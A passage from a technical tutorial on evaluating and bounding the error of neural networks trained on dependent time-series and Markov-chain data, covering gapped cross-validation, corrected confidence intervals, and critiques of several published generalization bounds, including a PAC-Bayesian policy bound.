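By the definition of $\beta$, treating the training data and the held-out stretch as independent changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(g)$ when a gap of $g$ steps separates them. For the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05, this change is at most 0.0026 with a gap of 50 steps. A single held-out stretch adds this error only once, whereas blocking adds such an error for every block. If the targets lie $K$ steps ahead of the inputs, the gap should be $K$ steps longer.

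Testing on one stretch uses only part of the data, so cross-validation tests on several stretches in turn and trains a new network each time. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) describes a version Racine proposed in 2000, in which the test set is a contiguous block and the $h$ steps on each side of it are also removed before training. With 10,000 steps, five blocks and $h=50$, the gaps remove at most 100 of the 8,000 steps outside the test block. In Racine's simulations this worked much better than cross-validation without gaps.

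*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) also describes a variant that shuffles the steps first and then removes the training steps close to any test step. On a slowly mixing path, this removes almost all the training data. With 20% of the steps in the test set and $h=50$, a training step is kept with probability $0.8^{100}$, or about two in ten billion.

Researchers already use gaps with neural networks. *Data re-uploading in Quantum Machine Learning for time series* (2025) evaluates its traffic forecasts using five-fold cross-validation with gaps, in which some training data may be later than the test data. For temperature curves, *Beyond average warming* (2026) also repeats the procedure with shifted block boundaries, so that the result depends less on where the cuts fall.

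Training on data from both sides of the test block is reasonable if the process is stationary. For a process that drifts, *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) describes testing only on the final block instead. Chittamuru and colleagues tuned their models with a scheme of this kind that used several growing training windows. They left no gap between the training and validation data, but their validation blocks are so long that few validation records lie close to the training data.

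Testing on fresh episodes estimates the average risk over a new trajectory, while testing on a long stretch from late in a trajectory estimates the stationary risk if the chain mixes well within that stretch. Neither estimates the error under a policy that visits other states.

### An error bar for 2,000 test steps

Suppose a classifier is always wrong in state $+1$ of the two-state chain and always right in state $-1$, so its true error rate is 0.5. On a test path of 2,000 steps, the usual 95% interval for independent data is

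$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{2{,}000}}=\pm0.022 .$$

The long-run variance of this loss is 19 times its variance at one step, so the interval should be about $\pm0.095$. The naive interval contains the true error rate only 35% of the time. If the loss has correlation $\rho^k$ at lag $k$, the equivalent number of independent samples is $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which is 105 here.

The correction depends on how the network's mistakes follow the state. The table assumes that, given the state, mistakes at different steps are independent.

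| Error rate in the two states | Naive interval | Corrected interval | Equivalent independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | ±0.022 | ±0.095 | 105 |
| 30% and 10% | ±0.018 | ±0.026 | 940 |
| 20% and 20% | ±0.018 | ±0.018 | 2,000 |

In practice one has to estimate the long-run variance from blocks, as in the section on wrong models. For the first classifier, one can cut the 2,000 steps into 20 blocks of 100 and compute the error rate in each. The standard deviation of the 20 rates, divided by $\sqrt{20}$, estimates the standard error. With the $t$ multiplier of 2.09 for 20 blocks, the interval is typically about $\pm0.097$, and its width varies by about 16% from path to path. Blocks of 10 steps are too short, because neighbouring blocks are then strongly correlated and the interval shrinks to about $\pm0.059$. One can check the block length by doubling it and seeing whether the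 interval grows.

To compare two networks, one should apply the same procedure to the difference between their losses at each step, because fluctuations that affect both equally then cancel.

These intervals rely on a normal approximation. A guaranteed interval is possible with an inequality by Paulin for functions of a Markov chain, which Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, use in the bound discussed below. For an average of $n$ losses between 0 and 1, it gives

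$$P\big(|\text{average}-\text{mean}|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{\tau_{\min}}\Big),\qquad\tau_{\min}=\inf_{0\le\varepsilon<1}\tau(\varepsilon)\Big(\frac{2-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $\tau(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps after which the chain's distributions from any two starting states are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. For the two-state chain the best choice is six steps, which gives $\tau_{\min}\approx59$ and an interval of $\pm0.23$.

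These intervals, like an estimated mixing time, cannot account for states the path never visits. In the two-room example, 14% of the 2,000-step paths that start in the near room never reach the far room. On those paths, the test gives an excess risk of 0.01, while the stationary value is 0.06.

### A bound for temporal convolutional networks

A bound on a network's error is informative only if it is smaller than the trivial one, which is 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Architecture-Aware Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, claim to give the first informative bound for deep networks on time series. They study temporal convolutional networks, in which each output depends only on current and earlier inputs. They assume a stationary process with $\beta(k)\le C_0e^{-c_0k}$.

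Their proof divides the path into blocks of $d+1$ steps and counts only the first step of each block as independent, although training uses every step. With $d=\lceil\log N/c_0\rceil$, a path of 16,384 steps and $c_0=0.5$ gives 780 blocks. The gap between risk and training loss is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$C_0+\frac{C_1R\sqrt{p\,n\,D\,\log N}+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N},$$

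where $D$ is the depth, $p$ the width of the convolution, $n$ the number of input features, $R$ a limit on the weights of each layer, and $C_1=8$.

The constant $C_0$ does not shrink as the path gets longer. It comes from the penalty $N\beta(d)$, and doubling $d$ would reduce it to $C_0/N$. But the proof would still have a more serious problem, because it replaces the number of blocks with the number of steps in the term that contains $\delta$. The underlying proposition allows any $d$ for a single fixed predictor. On the two-state chain with 10,000 steps and $d=200$, it bounds the error by 0.017 with probability 0.95, but for the loss that is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, the error exceeds 0.017 about 43% of the time.

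The claim that capacity grows with depth in proportion to $R\sqrt D$ also fails when $R$ is above 1. A network of 32 layers that each double their input multiplies it by about four billion, so the capacity has to grow like $R^D$.

The claim that the bound is informative also lacks numerical support. With $R=1$ and the shallowest networks Gahtan and Bronstein tested, the $C_1$ term alone is 1.3 for a path of 2,999 steps and 0.59 for one of 18,000. When they fitted the constants to their 288 runs, they obtained $C_0=2.57$, which is larger than any possible gap for a loss between 0 and 1.

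They compared autoregressive series with lag-1 correlations of 0.2 and 0.8, using 2,999 steps of the first and 18,000 of the second so that both had an effective sample size of 2,000. The mean gap between training and test loss was 0.074 for the weakly dependent series and 0.018 for the strongly dependent one. They conclude that networks can exploit dependence.

A simpler explanation is that the strongly dependent series had six times as many steps. The formula for the effective sample size applies to estimating the mean of the series. For predicting the next value with a correct model, the 18,000 steps are worth nearly 18,000 independent samples, as in the section on correct models. With six times the data, a gap that falls like $1/\sqrt N$ would be 59% smaller, and one that falls like $1/N$ would be 83% smaller.

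The evidence for a difference is also weaker than reported. Each condition had 12 runs, and the gaps had spreads of 0.081 and 0.036. If these are standard deviations, the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.045, not the reported value below 0.001.

### A bound used to train a policy

Zitouni and colleagues bound the return of a policy instead of a regression error. They keep a normal distribution over the weights of the policy network and compare it with a prior through the relative entropy $\text{KL}$. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the expected discounted return of a randomly drawn policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least the estimated return minus

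$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\min}}T\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{2H}}{1-\gamma^2}\Big(\log\frac{\sqrt2}\delta+\text{KL}\Big)}\,.$$

The method, PB-SAC, adds this bound to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Every 20,000 training steps, it collects 100 new episodes of 500 steps, adjusts the distribution over policies to improve the bound, and then retrains the value networks for the changed policy. Over a million training steps, these episodes total 2.5 million steps.

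The method can give a lower bound on the return above the trivial bound of 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\delta=0.1$, $\text{KL}=10$ and $\tau_{\min}=59$, the subtracted term is 19 on a scale that reaches 99. Zitouni and colleagues report informative bounds on four simulated robots, with returns competitive with those of soft actor-critic.

The guarantee depends on $\tau_{\min}$, which they estimate from how quickly the correlation between rewards decays. They take the largest of several estimates because too small a value makes the bound overconfident. They also tried fixed values from 1 to 1,000, and the bounds remained useful at large values. But by definition $\tau_{\min}$ is at least 4 even for independent data, so values below 4 are not valid. For the two-state chain, using the ordinary mixing time of 7 instead of 59 would make the subtracted term about three times too small.

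The episodes are independent of one another, so the proof can treat each episode's return as an independent observation between 0 and 99. The same argument then gives a subtracted term of 35 in the example, whatever the mixing time. This is smaller than the original term when $\tau_{\min}$ exceeds about 196.

Using whole episodes would also fix a gap in the proof. To evaluate policies other than the one that collected the data, the method multiplies each return by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded actions. Changing one late action can change this ratio, and therefore the whole episode's contribution. The proof accounts only for the discounted reward at that step, which is less than 1% of $R_{\max}$ at step 500.

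In simpler settings, a mixing constant can be estimated with a proven error bound. Karagulyan and Alquier (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, replace the mixing time with the pseudo-spectral gap from the section on network size and estimate that gap from the path. In their simulations, the resulting bound was nearly as tight as with the true gap. For one predictor on 10,000 steps of the two-state chain, their bound with the true gap is about 0.13, compared with 0.18 from blocking and 0.085 from the delayed game. The method covers finite state spaces and special cases such as autoregressive processes, and it assumes that the gap is not too small for the length of the path.

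### A bound from distances along the path

Maurer's bound can be very small when the data are simple. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 2,000 steps of the two-state chain and $\tau=50$, the bound is the sum of 0.010 for the distance of later steps from earlier ones, 0.0026 for $\varphi(\tau)$ and 0.004 for the remainder. The error rate is then at most about 0.017 with probability 0.95.

For images, Maurer computed only the distance term. He rotated a picture of a handwritten 3 by an angle that advanced steadily and occasionally jumped to a random value. In a second experiment, he also varied the picture's size. The term fell quickly as the number of images grew to 4,096, though more slowly when both angle and size varied. On the slower chain, it eventually fell below $\tau/n$, an optimistic stand-in for bounds that divide the sample size by the mixing time.

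He did not train a network, so there is no complete bound to compare with the trivial bound of 1. For a rough calculation, suppose two images with different labels are 0.1 apart. A classifier with zero loss on both must have a loss whose maximum rate of change is at least 20. The bound multiplies the average distance by twice this rate, so the average distance must be below 0.025 for the bound to be below 1.

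The user also has to know $\varphi(\tau)$, and outliers loosen the bound considerably. If distances and losses are at most 1, leaving out the worst 1% of the steps adds 0.15 to the bound, and leaving out 5% adds 0.54. A value network with noisy targets will rarely have a small loss at 99% of its training steps unless it has memorized the targets.

### Questions for a published guarantee

1. Which risk does the theorem bound? In the two-room example, the same network does well or badly depending on the choice.
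2. Which mixing condition does it assume? A condition on $\varphi(k)$ or a finite mixing time rules out even the autoregressive process.
3. How did the authors check the condition? An estimate from a single path is not enough, so look for restarts from different places or an argument from the known dynamics.
4. Must the model be correct? If so, plot the correlation of the residuals over time. Slow decay means that the noise does not average out as fast as the theorem assumes.
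5. What is the effective sample size in numbers, and is the path longer than the burn-in? Put the constants, the block length and the network's actual weights into the formula, and compare the result with the trivial bound.
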